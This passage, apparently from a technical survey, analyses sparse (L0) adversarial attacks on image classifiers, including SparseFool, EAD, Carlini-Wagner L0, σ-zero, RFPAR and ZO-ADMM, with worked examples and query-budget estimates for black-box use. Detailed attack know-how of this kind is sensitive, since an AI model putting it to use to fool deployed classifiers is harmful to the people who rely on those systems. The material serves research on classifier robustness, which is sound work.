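This matters to an attacker who estimates the slope of the loss and the count together. Cinà and colleagues divide their smooth stand-in for the count by $d$ to keep it between 0 and 1. If the exact count were scaled the same way, a forward difference would still add noise of about 99 to each entry, on top of loss slopes such as −0.8. Central differences remove both the noise and the count's effect on the estimate, so the attack runs as if it had no sparsity goal and changes every colour value.

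Estimating a gradient from queries helps when a function is unknown, but the attacker already knows how to count changed pixels. Access to the network's weights would not give this count a useful gradient either. Carlini and Wagner had exact gradients of the classifier and still considered L0 "ill-suited for standard gradient descent", so their L0 attack relies on repeated runs of an L2 attack.

### Why smoothing works for a label

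A hard label is also flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between, but its average over random noise has a useful gradient. In their label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues add uniform random noise to the image many times and average how highly the classifier ranks the target class. They use this average in place of the missing probability and estimate its gradient from queries.

The average works because it changes gradually as the image approaches the boundary between two classes. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the image is one $\sigma$ from the boundary, 16% of its noisy copies land on the other side. At half that distance the share is 31%, and on the boundary it is 50%. An attacker can measure this progress before the image's own label changes. Far from the boundary the signal almost disappears, since at five $\sigma$ only about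 3 copies in 10 million cross.

Each class fills a region with some volume, so random noise can land in it, but the set of sparse perturbations has zero volume. With three colour values, for example, the perturbations that change at most two of them form three flat planes, and a random point in space has zero probability of lying exactly on a plane. The same holds in an image with 3,072 colour values for the perturbations that leave at least one value unchanged, so an average over noise never includes them.

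In *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing*, Norkin, Pichler and Kozyriev (2023) give a condition under which the minima of a Gaussian-smoothed function approach those of the original as the noise shrinks, even if the original has jumps. The original must be lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never above the values that nearby points approach. It must also be possible to approach both the point and its value through points where the function is continuous. A hard label normally meets the condition, provided that an image exactly on the boundary is treated as a success. The pixel count fails the second requirement because it is continuous only where all $d$ values have changed, and there it equals $d$, so those points can never approach a lower count such as 20.

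Norkin and colleagues start with strong smoothing, which removes shallow local minima, and then reduce it in stages. This would not give the pixel count a useful gradient, because the smoothed count equals $d$ at every smoothing strength.

### Probes that do register the count

To lower the count, the attacker has to put a colour value back to exactly its original level. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) build their attack *RLGPA* on this operation. They start from an image $z_0$ that already fools the classifier and use a list $r$ of zeros and ones to record which changes to keep:

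$$z_i(r) = x_i + r_i\,(z_{0,i} - x_i).$$

Switching one entry of $r$ from 1 to 0 restores one colour value and lowers the count by 1. The attacker then uses a query to check whether the image still fools the classifier.

Central differences can give a nonzero estimate by accident. If a colour value has risen by exactly $h$, lowering it by $h$ restores the original value, and the estimate is $1/(2h)$.

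The other useful probe is a swap. Croce and colleagues restore some of the $k$ changed pixels and change an equal number of new ones. The count stays at $k$, and they use the measured loss to decide whether to keep the new set.

A series of small steps cannot easily swap one changed pixel for another. Suppose the budget is one pixel, and changing pixel A has lowered the margin from 1.5 to 0.4, while changing pixel B instead would make it negative. A continuous path that never changes two pixels at once must fully undo the change to A before changing B, so it passes through the original image, where the margin is 1.5. An attack that moves only in directions that lower the margin will not take this path. Croce and colleagues report a similar problem with projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and moves back inside the limit after each one. It estimates robustness accurately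 under L2 and L-infinity limits but not under L0, which they attribute to the discrete structure of the allowed set.

Even these probes do not use the count to rank the pixels. Restoring any changed colour value lowers the count by exactly 1, and restoring some values while changing an equal number of others leaves it the same. Which pixels are better choices depends entirely on the classifier.

### The number of supports and what NP-hardness means

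There are about $2 \times 10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker must also choose a new value for each.

The problem is hard because the effect of one change can depend on the others, not simply because there are many possibilities. If the classifier is linear, each colour value can lower the margin by at most a fixed amount, equal to its slope times the room it has to move. The attacker sorts these amounts and takes the largest until the margin is negative. With a margin of 1.5 and amounts of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the attacker needs three changes, since the top two add up to 1.4 and the top three to 1.8. Sorting finds the optimum even though the count is as flat as before and the number of supports is the same.

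Papers on sparse attacks often call the minimum-L0 problem NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most researchers believe none exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study whether flipping at most $k$ entries of a given input of zeros and ones can change a network's answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check. The result holds even for networks with only a few layers. For linear classifiers, they give a fast algorithm based on sorting.

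Their proof starts from vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem that asks for a small set of points in a graph touching every edge. A small network illustrates the connection. Give it one input per point, start from an all-black image, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } (a,b)} \max(0,\, 1 - x_a - x_b) \;-\; \tfrac12.$$

An edge with both ends at zero contributes 1 to the margin, so the margin cannot be negative until every edge has at least one changed end. Setting all the points of a cover to 1 brings the margin to −½. The smallest number of changed inputs is therefore the size of the smallest cover. This also holds when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, as colour values do. The restoration problem is hard too, because an attacker who starts from an all-white image and restores as many inputs as possible is again looking for the smallest cover.

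Other papers often support the claim less directly. Cinà and colleagues cite a 1997 article, published long before anyone described adversarial examples for deep networks. Zhou and colleagues cite SparseEvo, an earlier label-only attack. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) states NP-hardness under L0 as a theorem, but supports it by counting the steps of a grid search. The count shows that grid search is slow, but doesn't rule out a faster method.

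The result of Barceló and colleagues concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not establish that the smallest perturbation is hard to find for a particular trained classifier and photograph. Hardness is also not special to L0. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for some ReLU networks when each input can vary independently within its own interval, as under an L-infinity limit. According to *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020), even approximating the smallest distortion that fools a ReLU network is NP-hard. Gradient attacks nevertheless work well under L-infinity limits, so NP-hardness alone cannot explain why they struggle with L0. The pixel count's lack of a slope is a better explanation, because under an L-infinity limit small steps can reach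 every allowed image without first undoing earlier changes.

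## L2, L1 and smooth approximations as stand-ins for the count

The count of changed pixels has no usable gradient, so most gradient attacks minimise a surrogate distance that does have one, as an indirect way to keep the count low. The usual surrogates are L2, L1 and smooth approximations of the count. An example with five colour values, small enough to solve by hand, shows when minimising these surrogates changes the right values and when it doesn't.

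### A five-entry example

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1 on an image with five colour values. The attacker can raise each value by up to 1, and raising value $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers the margin by $w_i\delta_i$, with

$$w = (0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.1).$$

The attack succeeds when the summed effect $w\cdot\delta$ reaches 1. No single change is enough, because the largest effect one change can have is 0.9. Changing values 1 and 2 together can produce an effect of 1.5, so the smallest count is 2.

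The shortest perturbation in L2 points straight at the boundary. It is $w/\|w\|_2^2 = w/1.47$, which changes all five values.

| Perturbation | Changes | L0 (colour values) | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 minimum | 0.61, 0.41, 0.34, 0.14, 0.07 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.825 |
| Shortest with two changes | 0.77, 0.51, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.925 |
| L1 minimum | 1, 0.17, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

Spreading a change over more values lowers its L2 length. The squared length has slope $2\delta_i$, which is zero for an unchanged value, so the first tiny change to any value adds almost nothing to it. An attacker who started from the two-value solution and reduced L2 while staying on the boundary would end up with five changed values.

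The changes in the L2 solution are proportional to the slopes, so sorting them by size gives the same order as the gradient. If the attacker keeps only the two largest changes, the effect drops to 0.80, and enlarging both by 26% restores it to 1. On a linear classifier where every value has equal room to move, the $k$ steepest values always have the largest combined effect, so this is the right order for choosing which values to change.

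An estimated gradient need not reproduce this order exactly. Five of the ten possible pairs can reach 1, namely the four that contain value 1 and the pair of values 2 and 3. Swapping values 2 and 3 would not add a change, but an estimate that ranked value 1 too low could easily lead to a third change.

### When some values have less room

Now suppose value 1 already stands at 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2. Its effect is at most 0.18. Values 2 and 3 can still reach 1.1 together, so the smallest count remains 2. An attacker who follows the gradient's order changes value 1 and then value 2, reaches only 0.78, and has to change value 3 as well.

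The correct order ranks values by slope times room, which gives 0.18, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. Room usually varies within a photograph, since a colour value $x$ can rise by $1-x$ and fall by $x$. The attacker knows the room exactly without making queries, so only the slope needs estimating. Multiplying by the room also shrinks the noise in the slope estimate, so a value that can hardly move will seldom top the list by accident.

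### L1 as the convex envelope of the count

The case for L1 rests on a result about convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. Consider one colour value that can change by $t$, from 0 up to $u$. Its term in the count is 0 at $t=0$ and 1 everywhere else. A convex function that never exceeds this term is at most 0 at one end of the range and at most 1 at the other, so between them it cannot exceed $t/u$. That straight line is itself convex, which makes it the largest convex function below the count, or its convex envelope. For a whole image the envelope is the sum

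$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|\delta_i|}{u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the room in the direction of the change. If every $u_i$ is 1, this is L1.

In the version with equal room, minimising L1 means making each unit of change where it has the most effect. Value 1 goes to its limit for an effect of 0.9, and value 2 rises by 0.17 to supply the remaining 0.1, for a total change of 1.17. The envelope never exceeds the count, so every successful perturbation has a count of at least 1.17, and therefore at least 2 because the count is a whole number. The L1 solution changes two values, so it also minimises L0.

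Plain L1 fails to find the smallest count when value 1 has only 0.2 of room. Its minimum is (0.2, 1, 0.44, 0, 0), which changes three values for a total of 1.64, while raising only values 2 and 3 gives a total of 1.8. Plain L1 is no longer the envelope here, because the envelope divides each change by the room available, so each unit of change to value 1 counts five times as much. Minimising the envelope raises value 2 to its limit and value 3 by 0.8, which is the right pair. On a linear classifier, this weighted L1 always finds the smallest count because it fills the values one by one in order of slope times room.

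All of this applies to a count of colour values. For a count of pixels, the envelope's term for each pixel is the largest of its three scaled changes, $\max_c |\delta_c|/u_c$, rather than their sum. Once one colour value has changed, the other two can change by the same fraction of their room without increasing this term, whereas plain L1 adds up all three changes.

### SparseFool

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) applies the L1 relaxation to neural networks by treating the decision boundary near an image as flat. It first runs DeepFool, an L2 attack that repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linearised classifier. At the boundary point DeepFool finds, SparseFool subtracts the gradient of the original class's score from that of the new class to get the slopes $w$. It then moves the colour value with the largest $|w_i|$ until the image reaches the flat boundary,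 switching to the next largest whenever a value reaches its limit. If the real classifier still predicts the original class, the procedure repeats from the altered image.

The limits on colour values matter far more here than in a dense attack. A version of DeepFool that minimises L1 without limits fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When Modas and colleagues clipped the results to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%. The five-value example has the same problem, because the L1 minimum without a limit raises value 1 alone by 1.11, and clipping that increase to 1 leaves an effect of only 0.9.

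SparseFool also aims a chosen distance beyond the estimated boundary. Aiming further makes it succeed faster and more often, but it also changes more pixels. On CIFAR-10 its perturbations were 2.4 times sparser than those of the older attack JSMA. It still sorts by $|w_i|$ and ignores how much room each value has to change, so in the second version of the example it would change three values instead of two.

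Cinà and colleagues report much worse figures for SparseFool. In their CIFAR-10 tests, its median perturbation changed all 3,072 colour values on several networks, including an undefended one, but only 69 on another. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the original results and seem more likely to come from a problem with the code or settings than from L1 itself.

If SparseFool used estimated slopes, errors in them would cause extra changes. Suppose noise made value 4 look like the steepest, with a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.2. The attack would raise it to its limit, and that would appear to be enough. The next round would start with that change in place, and SparseFool has no step for undoing it. The attacker would also need new slopes at every boundary point, in addition to the gradients DeepFool uses to reach it.

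### Elastic-net attacks

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimise a mixture of L1 and squared L2 together with the loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,L(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss and the L2 term, then applies a shrinkage step for the L1 term. Shrinkage returns a colour value to its original level if its total change is at most $\beta$, and otherwise reduces the size of the change by $\beta$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the changes after a gradient step are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), shrinkage reduces them to (0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0, 0). Shrinkage produces exact zeros, whereas ordinary descent on L1 moves small changes towards zero but usually steps past it.

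An experiment on handwritten digits from MNIST shows how much this step matters. With it, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6, while L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40. When Chen and colleagues instead minimised the same formula by ordinary gradient descent, after rewriting each colour value so that it could not leave its range, the same increase in $\beta$ hardly affected L1 (22.5 against 22.3).

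On ImageNet, their attack had an average L1 distance of 41, compared with 232 for an L2 attack. However, its L2 distance was more than twice as large, at 1.60 compared with 0.71, and its largest single change was 0.29 compared with 0.03. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between norms when using estimated gradients.

Chen and colleagues report distances, not counts, for their elastic-net attack, but Cinà and colleagues later counted the colour values it changed. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, its median count ranged from 90 to 800, compared with 11 to 32 for Cinà and colleagues' σ-zero. On an undefended ImageNet network, the medians were 460 for the elastic-net attack and 5 for σ-zero. A small L1 distance therefore did not guarantee a small count, though the attack's squared L2 term, which favours spreading the change over many values, may be partly responsible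 for the high counts.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the shrinkage step as adding no change to a pixel whose gradient is small. With an estimated gradient, the step would also have to filter out noise. In the earlier ImageNet case with 5,000 noise patterns, about 6,800 of the 150,528 colour values would exceed a threshold of twice the noise's standard deviation by chance. A threshold high enough to exclude them all would also exclude every real slope below about 7% of the gradient's length, and the typical slope was 0.26% of that length. Coordinate-wise estimates suit shrinkage better because the attacker can leave unmeasured values unchanged.

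### Solving in L2 and removing pixels

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses L2 only to identify pixels that don't need to change. It first runs their L2 attack on the whole image. It then multiplies each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by the gradient entry $g_i$ at the altered image, which approximates how much that pixel contributed to lowering the loss. The attack restores the pixel that contributed least, keeps it fixed, and reruns the L2 attack on the others. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails.

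This procedure works in the five-value example even when the values have unequal room to change. If value 1 can change by at most 0.2, the L2 minimum is (0.20, 0.75, 0.62, 0.25, 0.12), and the contributions are 0.18, 0.45, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.01. The attack removes value 5, then value 4, then value 1, and stops with values 2 and 3, the best pair. L2 spreads the change across all the values, which makes it a poor measure of sparsity but here lets the attacker compare them within one successful perturbation.

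The attack can still remove values in the wrong order. Suppose the margin starts at 1.29 instead of 1. Values 2, 3 and 4 can then succeed with a combined effect of 1.3. But the attack would try to remove value 4 before value 1, because L2 changes value 4 only slightly, which makes its contribution small. Values 1, 2 and 3 reach only 1.28, so the attack stops with four values when three would be enough. Carlini and Wagner therefore call the final set minimal but possibly not minimum, because removing one more pixel makes the attack fail, but a different, smaller set may exist.

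The attack changed far fewer pixels than JSMA. When the target was a random wrong class, it changed 13 pixels on average on CIFAR-10, against 58 for the better of two JSMA versions, and 16 against 45 on MNIST. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 48 of 89,401 pixels to get any wrong answer, 410 to reach a random target class and 5,200 to reach the least likely class. Choosing which pixel to remove by the size of its change alone, instead of multiplying that change by the gradient, made the final count 1.5 times higher.

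Repeating the L2 attack with estimated gradients would take a very large number of queries. Going from 1,024 pixels to 13 one at a time takes 1,011 rounds. Even with one coordinate-wise gradient per round, at 6,144 queries each, the total is about 6.2 million. An attacker could instead remove pixels in batches, or measure each pixel's contribution directly by restoring it and checking the score, which takes one query per pixel and needs no gradient. Starting with too many changes and removing the least useful therefore carries over to black-box attacks better than the L2 optimisation does.

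### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that resembles it much more closely than L1 or L2:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat\ell_0}{\partial \delta_i} = \frac{2\sigma\,\delta_i}{(\delta_i^2+\sigma)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small constant, 0.001 by default. The table gives one colour value's term and its slope.

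| Change to the colour value | Term in the sum | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large change counts as almost exactly 1, and the curve is nearly flat there, so the attack can leave the change large. The curve is steep for a small change, which pushes the change back towards zero. The curve is flat at zero, so, like L2, it does not discourage the first tiny change to an unchanged value.

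σ-zero minimises the sum of a loss and $\hat\ell_0/d$. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the classifier is right, and zero once it is wrong, so the attack alternates between fooling the classifier and reducing the perturbation. At each iteration it divides the gradient by its largest entry, takes a step, clips the colours to their valid range, and restores every value that has changed by less than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly after a successful step and falls after an unsuccessful one. The step size starts at 1 and gradually decreases.

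In the equal-room example, the first step proposes changes of (1, 0.67, 0.56, 0.22, 0.11). The threshold removes the last two, and the attack succeeds by changing three values. Once the step size has fallen to about half, value 3 no longer passes the threshold, and the attack succeeds with two values. If value 1 has only 0.2 of room, clipping leaves its change below the 0.3 threshold, which removes it. The second step then succeeds with values 2 and 3.

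The threshold produces most of the sparsity. In an ablation on two CIFAR-10 networks, Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack and measured the median number of colour values changed, out of 3,072.

| Version of σ-zero | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold fixed at its starting value | 32 | 21 |
| Gradient not rescaled | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, gradient not rescaled | 505 | 144 |
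| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without the threshold, the smooth curve left small changes in nearly every value. The attack was also insensitive to the curve's shape. As $\sigma$ varied between 0.1 and 0.0000001, the median stayed between 12 and 14 on one CIFAR-10 network and between 5 and 7 on an ImageNet network. The ablation did not test the threshold without the curve, so it does not show how much the curve contributes.

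The complete attack found smaller perturbations than the other attacks in every comparison of this kind. On the four robust CIFAR-10 networks, its medians were 11, 15, 32 and 20 colour values. The closest alternative, which must start from an already misclassified image, had medians of 16, 17, 34 and 22. On ImageNet, the medians ranged from 3 to 23.

These tests used exact gradients. In a black-box version, the attacker would need to estimate only the loss gradient, because the slope of $\hat\ell_0$ can be calculated exactly from its formula. After a successful step, the loss gradient is zero, so a shrinking step needs only one query to check the result. If half of σ-zero's 1,000 steps required an estimate, a budget of 10,000 queries would leave about 18 queries for each estimate. With random directions, the cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient would be about 0.05 on a CIFAR-10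 image.

Rescaling also causes a problem when the largest entry is mostly noise. In the ImageNet case with 5,000 patterns, the threshold of 30% of that entry is about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, so about 14% of the colour values would pass it by chance in the first step. If the entries of the true gradient followed a bell curve, a similar number of values would pass, but they would be the influential ones.

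### Random masks

Another way to obtain a slope is to let chance decide which values change. The attacker fixes a possible change $v_i$ for each colour value, such as moving it to its limit, and gives it a probability $p_i$. A random mask $m$ then switches each change on ($m_i=1$) or off ($m_i=0$) independently. The expected count is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|m\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i ,$$

which has slope 1 in every $p_i$. Unlike normal noise, a mask leaves many values exactly as they were, so the average count depends on the probabilities.

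The attacker minimises the expected loss plus a weight $\lambda$ times the expected count. The slope of the expected loss comes from queries through the score-function formula, also known as REINFORCE:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\mathbb{E}\,L(x+m\odot v) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[L(x+m\odot v)\,\frac{m_i-p_i}{p_i(1-p_i)}\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side equals the average loss with change $i$ switched on minus the average loss with it switched off. It therefore measures the full effect of the change rather than the slope at the original image. In the five-value example with limited room, it gives value 1 an effect of 0.18 instead of 0.9, which puts values 2 and 3 first.

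Masks also let the attacker exchange one pixel for another gradually. In the previous section's one-pixel example, pixel A had brought the margin to 0.4, and small steps could not replace it with the better pixel B. Suppose B alone brings the margin to −0.1 and the two pixels' effects are additive. If the attacker lowers A's probability from 1 to 0 while raising B's from 0 to 1 at the same rate, the expected margin falls steadily from 0.4 to −0.1 and the expected count stays at 1.

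This relaxation does not change the lowest achievable loss. The expected loss is an average over masks, so for any set of probabilities, at least one mask has a loss no higher than that average. The best probabilities can therefore all be 0 or 1. But the search is still as hard as before, because the expected loss on a nonlinear classifier can have many local minima.

The estimates are also noisy. In the example with equal room and all probabilities at one half, if the attacker draws values 1 and 3, the margin falls from 1 to −0.4. The formula then gives slopes of (−0.8, 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, 0.8), while the true slopes are (−0.9, −0.6, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1). Subtracting the average margin from each result reduces the noise without shifting the average estimate. For a linear loss, the standard deviation with $n$ masks is then about $\|a\|/\sqrt n$, where $a$ lists the effects of the separate changes.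 Reducing it to 0.05, half the difference between the slopes for values 2 and 3, takes about 500 masks. Testing the five changes one at a time takes six queries, including one for the original image. NES applies the same formula to normal noise, and ranking pixels is difficult for the same reason when masks cover a whole photograph.

### Choosing the weight on sparsity

With a penalty, the attacker must also choose $\lambda$. In the equal-room example, a change is worth including if its effect exceeds $\lambda$. A value between 0.2 and 0.5 gives three changes, one between 0.5 and 0.6 gives two, and one between 0.6 and 0.9 gives a single change, which fails. The attacker cannot know these limits without knowing the effects.

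*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) deals with this by adjusting the penalty's weight according to the true count. Song and Jung use a smooth penalty to train networks that generate sparse perturbations against a substitute model. After each pass through the training images, they measure the share of pixels that actually changed, then raise the weight if that share is above the target or lower the weight if it is below. With a target of 10%, one generator's average success against five other convolutional networks rose from 33.0% to 42.1%, while its share of changed pixels fell from 11.7% to 10.8%. Another generator's success hardly improved (29.2% to 29.5%).

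The method controls only the average over many images. With the older fixed weights, more than 60% of the perturbations from two generators changed more than 10% of the pixels, even though the averages were close to 10%. An attacker working on one image can use the same kind of feedback, since counting the changed pixels takes no queries.

### A REINFORCE attack on pixels

Song, Ko and Jung (2025), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, use REINFORCE in a score-based attack called RFPAR. A small network, the agent, outputs the means and standard deviations of normal distributions, rather than a probability for every pixel. The attack draws a pixel's position and colours from these distributions, and sets each colour to zero or to the maximum. The reward is the fall in the correct class's probability, plus 1 if the classifier gives a wrong answer. REINFORCE adjusts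 the agent to make high rewards more likely.

RFPAR stores the best image found so far. When the reward has stopped improving for a while, it resets the agent and starts again from that image. With the default settings, it changes about two new pixels per round in a 224 by 224 image. Because the number of changed pixels can grow only by a fixed amount each round, RFPAR needs no penalty on the count. However, it never restores a pixel from an earlier round, even if changing that pixel later turns out to be unnecessary.

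Drawing positions avoids much of the noise in the mask method. If each round changes two pixels, only one other change obscures each pixel's effect, rather than thousands. The agent also estimates far fewer quantities than the mask method, which needs one probability per pixel. However, a normal distribution shifts towards the area around a successful pixel, so drawing positions this way works best if nearby pixels have similar effects.

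Song and colleagues tested RFPAR on six ImageNet networks, with 1,000 correctly classified images for each. It fooled them on 64% to 95% of the images with an average of 442 to 613 queries. It changed an average of 138 to 213 colour values per image, which is at least 46 to 71 pixels. Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels at random, succeeded on 51% to 89% of the images and changed 240 to 538 colour values. An evolutionary attack limited to 15 colour values succeeded on at most 14%. The comparison does not include Sparse-RS.

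RFPAR uses few queries, but its perturbations are large compared with those of σ-zero, which changed a median of 5 colour values on an undefended ImageNet network. The size of the gap is uncertain because the networks differ and an average is more sensitive to difficult images than a median.

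## Keeping the exact count and estimating only the loss

The count has no useful gradient, but an attacker can sometimes minimise it without one. Each colour value can only be changed or left alone, and if the rest of the problem is simple enough, the attacker can calculate the objective value for both options. The classifier's loss is not that simple, so the attacker first has to separate it from the count.

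### Two copies of the perturbation

Zhao and colleagues do this in an attack called ZO-ADMM. The second half of the name stands for the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to minimise a sum of two functions that need different treatment. The attack keeps two copies of the perturbation, $\delta$ for the loss and $z$ for the distance, and requires them to agree:

$$\min_{\delta,\,z}\; L(x+\delta) + \gamma D(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z = \delta.$$

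$D$ is the distance, which can be the exact count, and $\gamma$ is its weight. Only $z$ has to keep the colours in their valid range. A third list, the multiplier $\mu$, records how far the copies have disagreed and pushes them back together. Each round has three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z &\leftarrow \arg\min_z\; \gamma D(z) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|z-a\|_2^2, \qquad a = \delta - \mu/\rho,\\
\delta &\leftarrow \frac{\tau\delta + \rho z + \mu - \hat g}{\tau+\rho},\\
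\mu &\leftarrow \mu + \rho\,(z-\delta).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step doesn't involve the classifier, so it takes no queries. The second uses the estimated loss gradient $\hat g$ and a number $\tau$ that limits how far $\delta$ moves. The third adds the remaining disagreement to the multiplier. The parameter $\rho$ sets how strongly the attack penalises disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues replace the loss with its linear approximation in the second step, so each round needs only one gradient estimate, which takes 21 queries. Minimising the true loss would take many estimates per round. With L2 as the distance, their targeted attack on MNIST first succeeded after 494 queries on average, compared with 12,161 for ZOO.

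### The L0 step for one colour value

With the count as the distance, the first step splits into a separate problem for each colour value. Leaving the value unchanged ($z=0$) costs $\rho a^2/2$. If the attacker changes it, the best choice is $z=a$, which costs $\gamma$. Changing it is therefore cheaper exactly when

$$a^2 > \frac{2\gamma}{\rho}.$$

For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues set $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=10$, which puts the cut-off at $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.447. With these settings, the table shows the results of applying the first step to the same list $a$ with three different distances.

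| Distance | Rule | Result for a = (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | keep if above 0.447, otherwise zero | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| L1 | reduce by 0.1, stopping at zero | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
| Squared L2 | multiply by 10/12 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.42, 0.17, 0.08 |

The L0 rule leaves large changes at full size, whereas the L1 rule shrinks them all by the same amount. The L2 rule never reduces a change to zero.

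### Clipping after the threshold

ZO-ADMM applies the rule, then clips $z$ to keep colour values within their limits. For L1 and squared L2, clipping gives the exact solution because the objective for each value is convex in $z$. If its minimum lies outside the allowed interval, the best allowed point is the nearest end.

The count is not convex, and clipping can give the wrong answer. Suppose $a=0.5$ but the value can rise by only 0.2. The rule keeps the change because 0.5 is above 0.447, and clipping reduces it to 0.2. The cost is $1 + 5\times0.3^2 = 1.45$, while leaving the value alone would have cost $5\times0.5^2=1.25$. If $u$ is the room in the direction of the change and $a$ is larger than $u$, the correct test is

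$$u\,(2a-u) > \frac{2\gamma}{\rho}.$$

With 0.2 of room, a change is worth keeping only if $a$ exceeds 0.6. The two rules differ only when the room is smaller than the cut-off, and in that case the simpler rule keeps too many changes. This probably matters little on MNIST, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so they have either almost no room or almost the full range. In a colour photograph, many values have an intermediate amount of room.

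The corrected step also takes room into account when choosing pixels. If an unchanged value has slope $g$, its entry in $a$ settles at $|g|/\rho$, because the multiplier converges to the gradient. The correct test then becomes $u|g| - \rho u^2/2 > \gamma$. For small $\rho$, this requires the effect of the full change, slope times room, to exceed $\gamma$. In the five-value example with limited room, the test with $\gamma=0.4$ and $\rho=0.1$ admits values 2 and 3, the best pair. Thresholding first and clipping afterwards also admits value 1, which has the steepest slope but hardly any room.

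When the value has enough room to move, the entry condition is $|g| > \sqrt{2\gamma\rho}$, or about 4.5 with the MNIST settings. The slopes in the five-value example are at most 0.9, so $a$ settles at 0.09 or less, and even an early overshoot to twice that is far below the cut-off. The attack would stay at the original image even though changing two values is enough to succeed. This is the local-minimum problem again, because the exact step keeps the jump in the count. The settings therefore have to suit the scale of the classifier's scores.

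Lu (2012) proved in *Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for l_0 Regularized Convex Cone Programming* that a related method converges to a local minimum for convex losses with a penalty on the count and limits on each variable. This guarantee is weak here because almost any choice of pixels has its own local minimum.

### Three distances on MNIST

Zhao and colleagues ran ZO-ADMM on MNIST with each distance in turn. The images are greyscale, so each of their 784 pixels is a single value.

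| Distance minimised | Success | L0 (pixels) | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100% | 18.5 | 12.6 | 9.72 |
| L1 | 100% | 465 | 10.5 | 2.71 |
| L2 | 100% | 483 | 22.09 | 1.93 |

The 9.72 listed as an L2 length is too large to be one. If no pixel changes by more than 1, 18.5 changes have an L2 length of at most √18.5, or about 4.3. The figure would fit as a squared length. The true length would then be about 3.1, which is consistent with the L1 distance of 12.6 and is 60% longer than the L2 attack's 1.93.

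Replacing L2 by L0 in the same attack cut the number of changed pixels by a factor of 26, so a small L2 length is a poor indicator of how many pixels have changed. L1 did almost as badly as L2, which is surprising because its step sets every entry of $a$ below 0.1 to zero. The reason may be noise. With 20 random directions per estimate, the noise in each slope is about 22% of the gradient's length, while an evenly spread gradient has entries of 3.6% of that length.

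However, the test counts every nonzero change, even the faint ones. The L1 attack's 465 changes average about 0.023, or 6 grey levels out of 255, and no more than 105 of them on average can exceed 0.1. Zhao and colleagues don't report what happens if the attacker restores the faintly changed pixels to their original values and enlarges the other changes. Carlini and Wagner's repeated L2 attack got down to 16 changed pixels on MNIST. It used a different network and exact gradients, but the result suggests that L2 can help find the right pixels even though minimising it doesn't reduce the number of pixels changed. The table gives no query counts, and results from one small dataset of pen strokes on black don't show how the three distances would compare on photographs.

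### One copy and an L1 penalty

If the penalty is simple, the attacker can do without the second copy. A zeroth-order proximal method takes a step against the estimated loss gradient and then applies the penalty's exact step to the result:

$$\delta \leftarrow \arg\min_z\; \psi(z) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|z - (\delta - \eta\hat g)\|_2^2.$$

Here $\psi$ is the penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\psi$ is $\lambda$ times the L1 distance, this is the shrinkage step of the elastic-net attack, which reduces each change by $\eta\lambda$.

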